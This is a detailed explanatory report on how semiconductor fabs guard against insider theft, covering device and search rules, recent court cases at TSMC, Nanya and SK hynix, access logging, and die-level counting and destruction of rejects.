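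Cleaners and building maintenance workers are easy to overlook because their jobs have nothing to do with chips. Hsu says both could use their limited access to begin an attack. ENISA expects a policy for service staff and, where relevant, another for officials and firefighters, who may need to enter at short notice.

### Phones, laptops and paper

File server logs don't record someone photographing a screen, so a fab that monitors copying also has to control cameras. ENISA prohibits only the unauthorised use of cameras and recorders, so each site decides whether people may carry them.

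SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker, let people keep their phones but covered the lenses. When a reporter from Asia Business Daily attended the shareholders' meeting at its Icheon site in March 2023, staff checked identification at the entrance and had stickers placed over the front and back cameras. Company officials said that employees followed the same rule and that guards challenged anyone who removed a sticker. SK hynix changed the sticker design from time to time, presumably so that people could not keep a spare. Stickers are cheap and let people make calls, but they leave the phone's microphone and memory usable.

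In 2025, the security office at TSMC's Arizona fab helped visitors store their phones and luggage. The 2020 rules for contractors were stricter.

| Item | On the way in | On the way out |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphones, smartwatches, USB sticks, memory cards | Banned | Not applicable |
| Laptop for office use | Registered at the entrance and signed for by an employee; guards seal the USB and network ports | No special rule given |
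| Laptop for machine maintenance | Needs permission to enter the cleanroom | Hard disk formatted before it leaves the cleanroom |
| Discs, hard disks, confidential documents | Discs and hard disks need permission to enter the cleanroom | Release form |
| Paper used in the cleanroom | Cleanroom paper only | Stays inside unless TSMC approves its removal |

TSMC also forbade contractors to connect their laptops to its network. A seal on a port cannot stop anyone from using it, but a broken seal gives the guard at the exit a reason to ask questions. A quick format removes the index to the files but may leave much of the data recoverable. A fab that wants certainty can overwrite the disk, or supply the maintenance laptop itself and keep it on site.

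Contractors could keep paper documents in lockers inside the cleanroom or shred them. If they needed a copy outside, the host engineer checked the contents, and gate staff scanned the pages and kept a record. In an emergency, the host and gate staff could stamp a few sheets on the spot, while thicker bundles went into a sealed envelope with a serial number. Some building-services contractors carried an approved label that let them take documents through.

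Most of these steps put a second person in a position to notice a theft. For example, a contractor who wants to take a recipe out on paper has to show it to an engineer who can probably recognise it. The approved label is the exception, because the guard checks the person's status and may never read the page.

TSMC graded violations as minor, moderate or major. Three minor violations counted as a moderate one, and three moderate ones as a major one, so a contractor could permanently lose access after nine minor violations. For a major violation, TSMC could also fine the person's employer and stop doing business with it for a year. That is a serious threat to a cleaning company, but it is hard to imagine TSMC carrying it out against ASML, the Dutch company that supplies its most advanced lithography machines.

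The handbook lists carrying a USB stick or memory card among contractors' common violations, and many of these people surely just forgot what was in their pockets. A steady number of finds is a good sign because it shows that the guards are checking. If the number drops to zero, either everyone has learned the rule or the guards have stopped checking. Device bans are weakest against equipment built to escape notice, such as the hidden camera in a case at the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya.

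### Searching people on the way out

A fab has more reason to search people when they leave than when they enter, but ENISA says much less about exits than about entrances. It forbids taking equipment, information or software off-site without permission, and mentions spot checks, where local law allows them, only as an example of how to enforce this rule.

There is little public evidence about searches. In 2020, TSMC had guards at cleanroom checkpoints check contractors for unapproved paper, either everyone or a sample. Deliberately refusing a security check was a violation. In 2026, TSMC said its control-room staff in Arizona "occasionally" do searches, alongside patrols and inspections. Neither Arizona advertisement mentions metal detectors or X-ray machines, so it is unclear whether the fab uses them.

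Such machines are better at finding some goods than others. A walk-through metal detector sends out a changing magnetic field, which drives small currents in any metal that passes through, and the detector picks up the field from those currents. A finished accelerator on its module contains plenty of solid metal and should set it off. A bare die is a different matter. Even one of 800 square millimetres, at the full thickness of a 300 mm wafer, weighs only about

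8 cm² × 0.0775 cm × 2.33 g/cm³ ≈ 1.4 grams

Nearly all of this is silicon, and the copper wiring consists of fine, separate lines in very thin layers. A metal detector sensitive enough to pick up the copper would also react to belt buckles, zips and shoes, and the guards would soon lower its sensitivity.

An X-ray machine shows a packaged chip in a bag clearly enough, but the operator has to distinguish it from the chips in headphones or a car key. A thin bare die gives only a faint image among ordinary belongings, because silicon absorbs X-rays about as weakly as aluminium does. The usual machines also scan only bags, and an employer would struggle to justify exposing staff to radiation at the end of every shift.

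A guard who opens bags can find laptops, documents, boxed chips and whole wafers. A 300 mm wafer is hard to hide because it is large and breaks easily. A search cannot detect what someone has memorized. A guard also cannot tell by looking at a memory card whether it holds process recipes, so a ban on memory cards is easier to enforce than a rule about their contents. For bare dies, a search can only support the piece count, which may show that dies are missing even when guards find none at the gate.

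Searching everyone takes a lot of time. Suppose 6,000 people leave a fab each day and a bag search takes 30 seconds. Guards would spend 50 hours a day searching bags, and employees would lose at least as much time. If 2,000 people left within the same half hour, the fab would need 34 search lanes to avoid a growing queue.

Searching a random 5% instead would take only two and a half hours of guard time. Assume that a guard finds a small hidden item half the time, which may be generous. A thief who carries something out once has a 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% chance of getting caught. Someone who does it on twenty separate days faces much worse odds:

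1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

Random searches therefore work reasonably well against repeated small thefts but poorly against a single large one. The selection should also be truly random. If guards choose whom to stop, regular staff will learn the guards' habits, and people who look foreign or junior may be searched more often. A machine at the turnstile that picks people at random avoids both problems.

Employers may also have to pay workers for time spent in exit screening. In 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law did not require a warehouse contractor to do so. California's highest court ruled in 2020 that state law did require such pay, in a case about bag searches at Apple's shops. In Germany, the works council has a say in gate searches and electronic monitoring.

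Employees tend to accept searches more readily when the rules are clear and apply to everyone. Exempting managers would cause resentment and leave people with some of the broadest access on the site unsearched. Guards should go through the same checks when they finish work, preferably with someone from another team watching.

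## How insiders have taken chip secrets and how they were caught

In the best-documented theft from an advanced fab, TSMC engineers opened confidential files on their laptops while a former colleague photographed the screens. A gate search can find a laptop or a box of chips, but it could have done little to prevent this theft. This case and the others below all involve stolen information rather than wafers or chips.

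### TSMC and Tokyo Electron

Chen Li-ming was a yield engineer at TSMC's Fab 12 before he joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit. The Japanese company's products include etching machines, which remove material from a wafer to form the pattern of each layer. According to Bruyas (2026), in *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*, Chen Li-ming repeatedly asked former colleagues for information on how such machines perform in TSMC's 2-nanometre process, between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. A supplier with this information can adjust its own machine to suit the process, which improves its chance of winning orders.

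The news site Domino Theory describes the thefts, based on a summary of facts released by the court. In August 2023, Chen Li-ming met Wu Ping-chun, who still worked at TSMC, in an external meeting room at the company's headquarters in Hsinchu. Wu opened a file about the 2-nanometre process on his work laptop, and Chen Li-ming photographed it with his phone. In May 2025, Chen Li-ming photographed the file again at the home of another TSMC engineer, Ko Yi-ping, who had opened it through a remote connection.

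Between May 2024 and June 2025, a third engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, used a colleague's account and password to log in to a database he had no permission to use, according to *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026) from the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. He photographed confidential files and sent the pictures to Chen Li-ming.

| TSMC engineer | How Chen Li-ming got the material | Control that did not stop it | Sentence |
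|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Ping-chun | Photographed a laptop in a meeting room | File permissions | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | Photographed a remote session at Ko's home | Remote-access checks | 2 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | Received photographs of files opened from a colleague's account | Password login | 6 years |

TSMC's own monitoring exposed the scheme. Bruyas reports that the company noticed "abnormal access" to confidential files and filed a criminal complaint on 8 July 2025, almost two years after the meeting in Hsinchu. Investigators carried out searches and interviews from 25 to 28 July, and the authorities then detained Chen Li-ming, Wu and Ko. The public accounts do not specify which sessions looked abnormal. TSMC may have missed the 2023 session entirely, or it may have had a record of the session and understood it only later.

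Prosecutors charged Chen Wei-chieh, who was not among the first three suspects, in a second indictment in January 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *3 men, Tokyo Electron Taiwan indicted over new TSMC trade secret theft*, 2026). They credited Chen Li-ming with identifying him, which earned Chen Li-ming a reduced sentence. This suggests that the login records alone had not led investigators to Chen Wei-chieh, perhaps because the account belonged to a colleague.

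In March 2026, the court extended the detention of both Chens and listed the evidence against Chen Wei-chieh, which included TSMC's account and monitoring records, chat messages, printouts of email attachments and images of the photographed screens. He had quickly replaced his phone and work laptop when he learned that the others were under investigation, but the court had a record of the laptop's disposal and of the change in the phone's serial number.

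Lu Yi-yin, who worked at Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit, tried to remove evidence by deleting pictures that Chen Li-ming had taken of TSMC material. She later discovered that the pictures had been restored and told her employer, which informed the investigators. According to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026), investigators found TSMC secrets still in the unit's cloud storage. The court described the cause of the restoration as unknown, but cloud services often keep deleted files for a while, which might explain it.

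### The sentences and the fine

On 27 April 2026, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison. It convicted him of four offences of photographing confidential files and one of receiving files from Chen Wei-chieh. Prosecutors had asked for 14 years for Chen Li-ming, nine for Wu and seven for Ko on the charges in the first indictment.

Wu and Ko received much less than that because they confessed and TSMC forgave them in writing. Chen Wei-chieh admitted copying and sending the material but denied the national-security offence, and TSMC did not forgive him. Giving weight to forgiveness encourages suspects to cooperate early, which helps a company find out what it has lost. It also gives the victim some influence over the punishment.

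The court treated Chen Wei-chieh's files as especially sensitive because they concerned TSMC's 14-angstrom (1.4-nanometre) process, the generation after 2 nanometres. Focus Taiwan calls it a 14-nanometre process, which would be a far older technology, but Domino Theory quotes the court as using angstroms. The mistake may come from Taiwan's list of protected technologies, which uses 14 nanometres as its threshold.

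The court fined Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit NT$150 million, or about US$4.8 million. It suspended the fine for three years on condition that the unit pay the same total within one year, with NT$100 million going to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. Prosecutors had charged the unit with failing to supervise Chen Li-ming adequately, and the Taipei Times reports that the unit's first indictment contained four counts under the National Security Act.

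The judge believed that Chen Li-ming mainly wanted to "improve his personal work performance", according to *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*, an Associated Press report published by WOKV. Tokyo Electron stressed that neither the court nor its own investigation had found that the company organised the theft. Its Taiwan unit told Reuters in May that it would not appeal, which ended the case against the unit (Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*).

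The Supreme Court rejected appeals by both Chens on 30 July 2026. Wu and Ko had not appealed, so all four prison sentences are final. Lu received a suspended ten-month sentence for destroying evidence and was still appealing at that point, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*.

TSMC told the court that its secrets had gone no further than Tokyo Electron and its Taiwan unit. This is somewhat reassuring, because TSMC had more reason than anyone to look for a wider leak. But it had settled with both companies, and it still needs Tokyo Electron's machines. Equipment makers sell to several competing chipmakers, so knowledge that reaches a supplier can benefit a rival even if nobody hands over a document.

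### The indictments of July and August 2026

Two further Taiwanese cases involve allegations of planned transfers to China. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (2026) reports that on 20 July 2026 prosecutors announced charges against a former TSMC executive for allegedly trying to leak the company's core technologies to China. A day later, the trade newspaper DIGITIMES reported four defendants, all former TSMC employees (Chen (2026), *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*). The executive may be one of the four, but the reports do not establish this.

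Managers are difficult for a fab to monitor for insider theft because they have good reasons to read documents from many projects. Opening a wide range of files therefore looks less unusual for a manager than for an operator.

The other case involves the memory maker Nanya. In August 2026, prosecutors in New Taipei charged one of its former senior engineers with secretly filming confidential information in the hope of getting a well-paid job in China (Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026)). According to Tom's Hardware's *Engineer used 360-degree cam hidden in bag of snacks*, which relies on Taiwan's Freedom Times, the engineer resigned in mid-February and stayed until mid-April. On three weekend days in that period, late at night or early in the morning, he allegedly went to restricted offices with a small camera hidden among snacks and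 recorded 32 files.

He reportedly used his own valid login and opened the documents on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on a central server. Engineers see a desktop on their screens, but the files stay on the server, so a company can block all downloads and still let people work. This does not stop someone from pointing a camera at the screen.

Nanya's IT security team reportedly traced the camera by its Bluetooth and Wi-Fi signals. A wireless device sends out short signals that identify it, and receivers in several rooms can estimate its position from the signal strength. This method misses devices that do not transmit. It also picks up many approved headphones and laptops, so a fab needs a list of approved devices to compare the signals with.

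The alleged timing would have offered another chance to catch him. Take the earlier example of a fab with 10,000 staff, of whom 500 leave in a year. If each gives two months' notice, about 83 people are working out their notice at any moment. Suppose 2% of them come in at night on a given weekend:

500 × (2 / 12) × 0.02 ≈ 1.7

Security staff would have fewer than two people to check each weekend, so this sensible precaution would take little work. They could ask each person's manager whether the visit was necessary and look at which files the person opened. The rule would not have helped against Wu, Ko or Chen Wei-chieh, since no published account suggests they were about to leave TSMC.

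The Nanya allegations are not proven, but an earlier case against another former Nanya engineer ended in a conviction. The Taiwanese law firm TIPLO (2024) reports that the engineer was sentenced to one year and ten months for copying 20-nanometre technology without permission.

Taiwan wrote its trade-secret laws mainly with Chinese theft in mind, but the two prominent TSMC cases of 2025 involved a Japanese partner and an American competitor. In the American case, TSMC accuses a former executive of taking secrets to Intel, and prosecutors were still investigating in April 2026. A fab that watches only for contact with Chinese companies would miss an engineer's meeting with a familiar supplier.

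### SK hynix and the shopping bags

The memory maker SK hynix bans USB drives and records the content, user and purpose of what people print. One employee still took out about 4,000 printed pages in her backpack and shopping bags. The pages contained solutions to problems in chip production. According to Tom's Hardware's *South Korean engineer smuggled out shopping bags*, she joined the company in 2013 to analyse chip defects, became a team leader for business customers at its Chinese subsidiary in 2020, and later left for a better-paid job at Huawei.

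The article states that she printed for four days at around 300 pages a day, which would make only 1,200 pages. At that rate, 4,000 pages would take more than 13 days. If she did finish in four days, she must have printed about 1,000 pages a day. Either way it was a lot of paper. An A4 sheet of ordinary office paper weighs about 5 grams, so if she printed on one side only, the total was

4,000 × 5 g = 20 kg

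This is 1.5 kg a day at the slower pace and 5 kg at the faster one. A guard who opened her bags would have seen it, but might have accepted that a team leader takes documents home.

The employee argued that she had printed the pages to study them and to hand over her work properly. The judges did not believe her, partly because she had printed them shortly before leaving for Huawei. The court also noted that security at SK hynix's Shanghai office seemed less strict than elsewhere in the company. The Yeoju branch of the Suwon District Court, a trial court, sentenced her to 18 months in prison and fined her 20 million won (about US$14,300). The sentence was low partly because there was no direct evidence that anyone had used the technology and SK hynix reported no specific damage.

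Her excuse is hard to dismiss at the time of printing, because departing employees do have to hand over their work. A manager can make it easier to check by agreeing with the employee on a list of handover documents. The employee then has to explain printing anything else.

In August 2026, the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK hynix employee. According to *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026), the employee leaked secrets about image sensors, the chips that capture pictures in cameras, to Chinese companies while looking for a job. One possible employer was HiSilicon, Huawei's chip unit.

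The two reports almost certainly concern different people, although both received the same sentence. An appeal in the shopping-bag case, which was tried in Yeoju, would not normally go to Seoul, because Suwon has its own high court. The stolen technology also differs, and the second case involves several companies.

### Why these cases give no detection rate

All of these people became publicly known because someone noticed them and reported them to the authorities. Their cases help explain how thefts happen, but they can't be used to estimate how many a fab catches.

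Including the earlier Nanya conviction, there are six cases here in which courts have convicted someone or prosecutors have brought charges. Assume that all six thefts really happened. If companies catch and report 90% of thefts, there were about seven in total. If they catch and report only 10%, there were 60:

6 / 0.9 ≈ 7

6 / 0.1 = 60

The public would see the same six cases in both situations. More convictions next year would not settle the question either, because they could result from more theft, better monitoring or prosecutors who are more eager to bring cases.

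The known cases also give a distorted picture of the methods. Someone who steals repeatedly for two years gives the company more chances to notice than someone who photographs one page. Logs can catch a thief, as they did in a case that began with a suspicious entry, but thefts that leave no such entry are much less likely to appear among the known cases. TSMC's monitoring succeeded after two years, but neither the success nor the delay shows how often monitoring works.

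Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about the thefts they do discover. Publicity may worry customers, and a trial requires the company to show its secrets to more people. In a separate case about an older 0.13-micron process, TSMC asked the court to restrict access to the files. The judges allowed the defendant and his lawyer to read certain documents only at the court and on its equipment, without copying them out or photographing them. A company that doubts such restrictions would protect its secrets may prefer to dismiss the employee quietly.

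### Permissions and borrowed passwords

Need-to-know rules blocked Chen Wei-chieh's own account from the database, so he used someone else's. Wu and Ko presumably had permission to open the material they showed. For people like them, the fab can only narrow the permissions, for example by showing an etching engineer the results for one machine and not the whole process. Engineers will reasonably object if this stops them from finding faults that involve several steps.

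The published accounts describe Chen Wei-chieh's colleague as unaware of the scheme. The colleague may not have known that someone else had the password, or may have shared it as a favour without knowing why it was wanted. Training can discourage employees from sharing passwords, but protecting against a stolen password requires a second proof of identity, such as a fingerprint or a physical security key. People can still lend a security key, although its owner will notice fairly soon if it is missing.

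A borrowed account becomes visible when it is active while its owner is somewhere else. The fab can look for this by comparing logins at office computers with the badge records. Suppose each borrowed session has a 20% chance of taking place while the owner is off site. The chance that at least one of ten sessions does so is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The comparison is far less useful for remote logins, because the account's owner is supposed to be off site. For those logins, the fab has to check whether the account is logged in from an unfamiliar computer or from two computers at once.

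### Logs and alerts

Download and print logs record which account moved which document, when and where to. A log of 4,000 printed pages helps a prosecutor afterwards, but it prevents the theft only if someone reads it before the pages leave the building. A print limit forces an earlier review. If staff needed approval to print more than 50 pages a day, someone who avoided asking would need 80 working days, or about four months, to print 4,000 pages.

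IT administrators may be able to change the logs of their own activity. The fab can reduce this risk by immediately copying the logs to a system run by a different team. If the two copies differ, either someone has altered one or the system has failed.

Unusual-access alerts compare what an account does with what is normal for that person or job. Suppose an engineer opens 40 confidential files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10, and the fab sets the alert at 70. If daily use follows a normal distribution, an honest engineer will exceed this on about 0.135% of days. In a fab with 10,000 such engineers, that produces

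10,000 × 0.00135 ≈ 14 false alerts a day

Two or three analysts could handle this. But real workloads rise before deadlines, so the true number would probably be higher, and the analysts might start closing alerts without looking closely.

A thief who opens five extra files a day would rarely trigger this alert. Over 60 working days, that adds up to 300 extra files, almost four times the standard deviation of a 60-day total (10 × √60 ≈ 77), so the fab should count files over months as well as days. This calculation assumes that each day's count is independent of the last, and an honest engineer who joins a busy project for three months would have a similar total.

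Counting files would probably not have exposed the meeting in Hsinchu, where Wu seems to have opened a single document. Detecting that kind of access requires checking whether the file fits the engineer's current work and whether the time and place make sense. These checks depend on accurate records of who works on what, which someone has to keep up to date.

### Remote access

Fabs run day and night, so some engineers need to connect from home when a machine fails. The company can require a work laptop, check the user's identity and keep the files on its own servers. In the 0.13-micron case, TSMC told the court that it strictly controls how staff connect remotely to its servers from work computers.

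Such checks can confirm that the right engineer is using the right laptop, but, as Ko's case shows, they do not detect a guest sitting next to him with a phone. The safest response is to make the most sensitive documents available only on site, where the fab can also restrict phones. Engineers on call could still see the machine's alarms and current settings from home.

An engineer will sometimes need a restricted document at three in the morning to fix a fault. A manager can then give the engineer access for a few hours and record the fault. An auditor can later look for sensitive files opened from home with no matching fault, but this would miss a theft timed to coincide with a real repair.

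### What a photograph leaves behind

File controls work on actions such as copying, printing, emailing and saving to a drive. Photographing a screen involves none of these, because a separate device makes the copy. The log shows only that an engineer opened the file. Encryption does not help, since the computer has to decrypt a document before anyone can read it.

A photograph captures only what is visible on the screen, so it is a poor way to steal something as large as a chip layout. But a table of etching results or a page of machine settings may fit in one picture, so process knowledge needs more protection against cameras than layouts do.

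The log still records which account opened the file, when and on which computer. Investigators can compare this with visitor records and badge data to find out who could have been in the room. They may also find the picture on a phone, in a chat or in the recipient's storage, as they did with Chen Li-ming's pictures at Tokyo Electron. Each time someone forwards a picture, they create another copy that may survive.

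Screen watermarks help trace a recovered picture to its source. Watermarking software either displays the user's name and the time faintly across the document or hides a code in small changes to the image. The mark repeats across the whole screen, so even a picture of one corner can identify the session. Published accounts of the TSMC trial do not mention watermarks, so it is unclear whether they played any part.

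A watermark may deter someone who knows it is there, but it can't alert the fab when someone takes a photograph. The company has to obtain a copy first, and by then the secret has already leaked. The watermark also identifies only the account, which someone else may have been using. If Chen Wei-chieh's pictures had carried one, it would have shown the name of the colleague whose password he borrowed.

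## Counting wafers, chips and rejects

Someone can carry a bare die through a gate search unnoticed, but the stock will then be one piece short. To detect the shortage, staff have to know how many pieces should be at each step and count how many are there.

### Following a lot through production

The expected number comes from the manufacturing execution system (MES), the software that records each production step. When a lot starts, the MES holds the lot number, the identity of each wafer and the planned sequence of machines and recipes. Each wafer normally has its own code, laser-marked near the edge, so staff can identify a wafer even if it is returned to the wrong slot. ENISA requires a site's control system to ensure that only planned recipes run, in the correct order, and that the site documents every manufacturing step.

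Wafers travel in a FOUP (front-opening unified pod), a closed plastic carrier that usually has 25 slots. In most 300 mm fabs, small vehicles on ceiling rails carry the FOUPs between storage and the machines. A machine reads the carrier's tag, opens its door and uses a sensor to check which slots are full. If the MES lists 25 wafers and the sensor detects 24, the machine can stop and alert an operator. An advanced chip needs many hundreds of steps, so the fab automatically counts each lot hundreds of times.

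Fabs adopted closed carriers and automatic transport mainly for cleanliness and speed, but a side effect is that few people touch a wafer by hand. The exceptions need more attention. Engineers may split a lot to try two recipes, which gives part of it a new number, or pull out a single wafer for inspection. Wafers also break. A whole one at full thickness weighs

π × (15 cm)² × 0.0775 cm × 2.33 g/cm³ ≈ 128 grams

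The fab can weigh the fragments of a broken wafer to check that none are missing, but a piece the size of an accelerator die weighs only about 1.4 grams, and that much silicon can easily be lost in the machine as splinters. A photograph of the fragments laid out in the shape of the wafer would be better evidence.

Wafers change carriers when they move to another plant. They arrive in a shipping box at the Singapore plant where UTAC adds bumps. An operator loads the box on one side of a sorting machine and an empty FOUP on the other, and scans the wafers as they move into the FOUP. Each production job gets its own lot number and a process traveller, a document that stays with the lot.

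A UTAC plant in Thailand, which tests wafers and packages chips, also uses the traveller when loading test programs. The operator scans the traveller's barcode, and the system downloads the test program only if the lot's details match its own records, according to UTAC's *UTL3 Public Site Security Target* (2018). UTAC probably does this mainly to avoid testing a chip with the wrong program, but the check should also make it harder to run wafers that are missing from the records.

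### From wafers to dies to packaged chips

Wafer test produces a wafer map, a file that gives the position of each die and its test result. The map and the wafer stay together until the wafer is cut, and before then nobody can remove one die without visibly damaging the rest. Cutting turns a lot of 25 wafers with 64 candidate dies each into 1,600 loose pieces, each small enough to fit in a pocket.

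The plant therefore has to change what it counts. UTAC balances its count of whole wafers in Singapore, which makes sense because wafers leave that plant in one piece. In Thailand, where it cuts wafers up, UTAC traces each die and each packaged unit.

For some orders, the Thai plant delivers good dies on a reel of tape. A machine downloads the wafer map, picks out the dies that passed and leaves the others behind. UTAC calls what remains the wafer skeleton. Staff account for it, pack it, seal it and send it to reject control.

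The skeleton is useful evidence because its gaps should match the map. If 45 of the 64 dies on a wafer passed, the skeleton should have 45 gaps and 19 rejects. A 46th gap means a die that the map lists as a reject is missing. This check works only while the rejects are still in place, so a plant should do it before anyone tips them into a bin.

Packaging changes the unit again. Suppose that 1,120 of the lot's 1,600 dies pass, a yield of 70%, and that the plant builds them into accelerators with two dies and eight memory stacks each. That makes 560 packages. At a packaging yield of 80%, 448 of them work and 112 fail:

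448 × 2 + 112 × 2 = 1,120 dies

The plant has to convert its package count back into a die count like this to tell whether it used all the dies it took from the store. It also has to count the 4,480 memory stacks separately.

Rejects are expensive by this stage. By Epoch AI's estimates for the B200, the dies, memory and packaging in each failed package cost about $4,900, so the 112 failed packages cost about $550,000 to make. The company may value them at nothing in its accounts, and a financial stock list may leave them out, so the security department should keep its own list of rejects.

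### The balance

At any plant and for any period, the pieces should satisfy a simple equation:

opening stock + received = shipped + destroyed + samples + closing stock

"Samples" here means pieces out of the normal flow for testing or analysis. The next table applies the equation to the lot of 25 wafers just after cutting, at a plant that ships loose dies and had none of these in stock before.

| | Good dies | Rejects | Total |
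|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Received | 1,120 | 480 | 1,600 |
| Shipped | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 |
| Destroyed | 0 | 450 | 450 |
| Samples | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Closing stock | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The last four lines add up to 1,600, so the lot balances. Each of the 480 rejects must still exist or have a destruction record. Here, 450 have a record, 20 are in a laboratory and 10 are waiting in a locked cabinet.

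Good dies and rejects need separate columns because a single total would not show that a die had been put in the wrong group. If an operator drops a good die into the reject tray, the total is still 1,600, but there is one good die too few and one reject too many. Most such misplacements are surely accidental, but they matter because the next person to handle the tray may treat its contents as worthless.

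The equation works as a check only if someone physically counts the closing stock. A clerk could calculate it instead:

1,600 − 1,100 − 450 − 32 = 18

A number obtained this way makes the equation balance every time, even if the cabinet is empty. Someone has to open the cabinet and check that it holds 8 good dies and 10 rejects. Someone also has to count the 450 dies due for destruction before they go into the shredder.

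Some orders will also fail to balance without any theft, because dies crack, stick to the tape or fall into a machine, and people miscount. If a plant closes 200 orders a week and 2% of them do not balance at first, it has four gaps to explain each week. That is manageable, but the supervisor has to look for the missing pieces. If the plant accepts "lost in machine" without a search, it will eventually write off a stolen die the same way.

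### Zero balancing at UTAC and ASE

Zero balancing applies this equation at every step, and the difference between the two sides should be zero. The most detailed public description comes from ASE's ChungLi factory. According to Hsu, ASE knows the number of good and bad dies on each wafer and in each production order. The rejects stay with the good parts through the whole process, and staff update both counts at every step. Before closing an order, ASE calculates a final balance that documents the history of the good and bad parts.

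Keeping the rejects with the order lets staff recount the whole order at any point, though the rejects take up space and somebody has to carry them around. If a plant removes rejects early and stores them together, the rejects from many orders become mixed, and staff can no longer trace a shortage to a particular lot.

Counting at every step also narrows an investigation. If an order passes through 12 steps, with ten different people working at each, a plant that counts only at the end has 120 people to consider when a die goes missing. Counting at every handover lets investigators start with the ten who worked at the step where the die disappeared.

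The three plants differ in how they control handovers.

| Plant | Unit in the balance | Control on handling |
|---|---|---|
| UTAC, Singapore | Wafer | Cameras |
| UTAC, Thailand | Die or packaged unit | Two people; caged trolleys with combination locks for reels |
| Hsu on ASE, ChungLi | Good and bad dies | Automated check or confirmation by two employees |

During counting, a second person is more useful than a camera, because a colleague can notice that a tray holds 47 dies instead of 48, which a ceiling camera probably can't show. The camera helps later, when investigators want to know who opened the tray. Both cost less when there are fewer handovers, which is another reason to let machines do most of the moving.

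UTAC's plan for Singapore does not list zero balancing among the measures against planned theft, even by employees, and neither does the summary table in its Thai plan. But in the Thai plan's description of the threat, UTAC acknowledges the risk of theft by employees during production and names zero balancing as a response, with lists of all passing and failing parts at arrival, during production and at departure. The company evidently relies on the count against lone thieves, and the tables are incomplete.

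A plant can reconcile its counts only if it knows how many pieces it received. At incoming inspection, ASE counts boxes, checks any seals, and holds anything it cannot identify in secure storage. This inspection will not reveal that a sealed box is one die short. Staff discover the shortage when they open the box and count its contents, and by then the sender may dispute where the loss happened. The two companies therefore need to agree on the number of pieces in each box before it ships.

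These documents show that counting individual dies is practical in a working factory, at least for security chips.

### Storing and destroying rejects

Hsu describes ASE's principle that rejects are identified and handled in the same way as working devices. In practice, this means locked storage, a label, a count and a signature at each handover. ASE collects good and rejected products separately, inside the security area and on camera. Among the accidents it has to prevent, it lists the disposal of security products in ordinary waste, which could happen if a cleaner empties the wrong bin.

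When a new product starts at UTAC's Thai plant, the customer chooses whether UTAC destroys the rejects or sends them back. ASE's policies also allow both options, although Hsu states elsewhere that the plant returns rejects to the customer. Returning them lets the customer inspect and analyze the pieces itself, but rejects need the same protection in transit as good chips. UTAC uses the same packaging requirements for both.

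For destruction, ENISA has rules of different strength in version 1.1 of its requirements:

- Where confidentiality matters, a site must destroy unneeded products and rejects so that nobody can use the remains in a way that affects the product's confidentiality.
- The destruction process should allow the site to trace every piece.
- As examples, ENISA mentions recording the destruction on camera and shredding wafers, dies and packaged chips in a rolling mill so that each edge of every die is cut three times.

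The camera and the mill are optional, but UTAC's Thai plant does follow the example of three cuts and provides a scrap certificate afterwards.

The example suits small smart-card chips better than accelerators. A square die of 800 square millimetres has edges about 28 millimetres long. Three evenly spaced cuts in each direction would divide it into 16 fragments of about

7 mm × 7 mm ≈ 50 mm²

Each fragment would be larger than many complete smart-card chips and would hold a sixteenth of the accelerator's circuitry. Nobody could run software on it, but a laboratory could study the transistors and wiring. To meet the compulsory rule for a die this large, a site would probably have to cut it into much smaller pieces. A mill with closely spaced blades would do this automatically, since it would cut a large die many more times than a small one.

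Shredding also makes it impossible to count the pieces afterward. At 1.44 grams each, the 450 rejects from the example weigh about 650 grams. If 0.5% of the material escapes as dust or sticks to the blades, the output is about 3 grams lighter than the input, which is about the weight of two dies. Weighing the remains can therefore confirm that a large batch was shredded, but not that the last few dies were included. Counting is most reliable just before shredding, with two people watching the tray until it is empty.

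A certificate from an outside contractor is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the contractor signed for a quantity. UTAC therefore has a qualified employee supervise both the transport and the destruction. This takes a day of that employee's time, so managers will be tempted to destroy rejects less often. The stock of rejects then grows, and so does the potential loss from a break-in.

### Samples, failure analysis and returns

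Some chips have to leave the normal production flow. A customer may want early engineering samples to test its software, and the quality department takes chips for reliability tests, which often run for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Failure-analysis engineers grind down or dissolve a package to find out why the chip inside does not work. If the security department tried to ban these exceptions, the engineering staff would oppose it.

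In Thailand, UTAC requires that pieces removed for quality checks either go back to the step they came from or go into secure storage and then be destroyed. The rule is sound because it doesn't let engineers keep pieces anywhere else, such as in a desk drawer. To enforce it, the plant has to record who took each piece, why, and when it is due back.

The number of pieces outside the normal flow can become surprisingly large. If a plant sends 20 rejects from each lot to the laboratory, processes 40 lots a week and keeps each piece there for four weeks, the laboratory holds

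20 × 40 × 4 = 3,200 pieces

If the average stay doubles to eight weeks, the number of samples out doubles too, even if requests stay the same. A weekly list of overdue pieces is therefore a useful control, and it takes little work. It will mostly catch engineers who forgot to return something, but it also makes it harder for anyone to keep a die indefinitely by calling it a sample.

Chips destroyed in analysis are also hard to account for, because there may be little left to return. An engineer who has ground a die away can hand back only a stub of packaging or a few slices set in resin. The laboratory should keep these remains, with photographs that identify the die before and after the work. Otherwise, a thief could explain a missing chip as "used up in analysis" as easily as "lost in machine".

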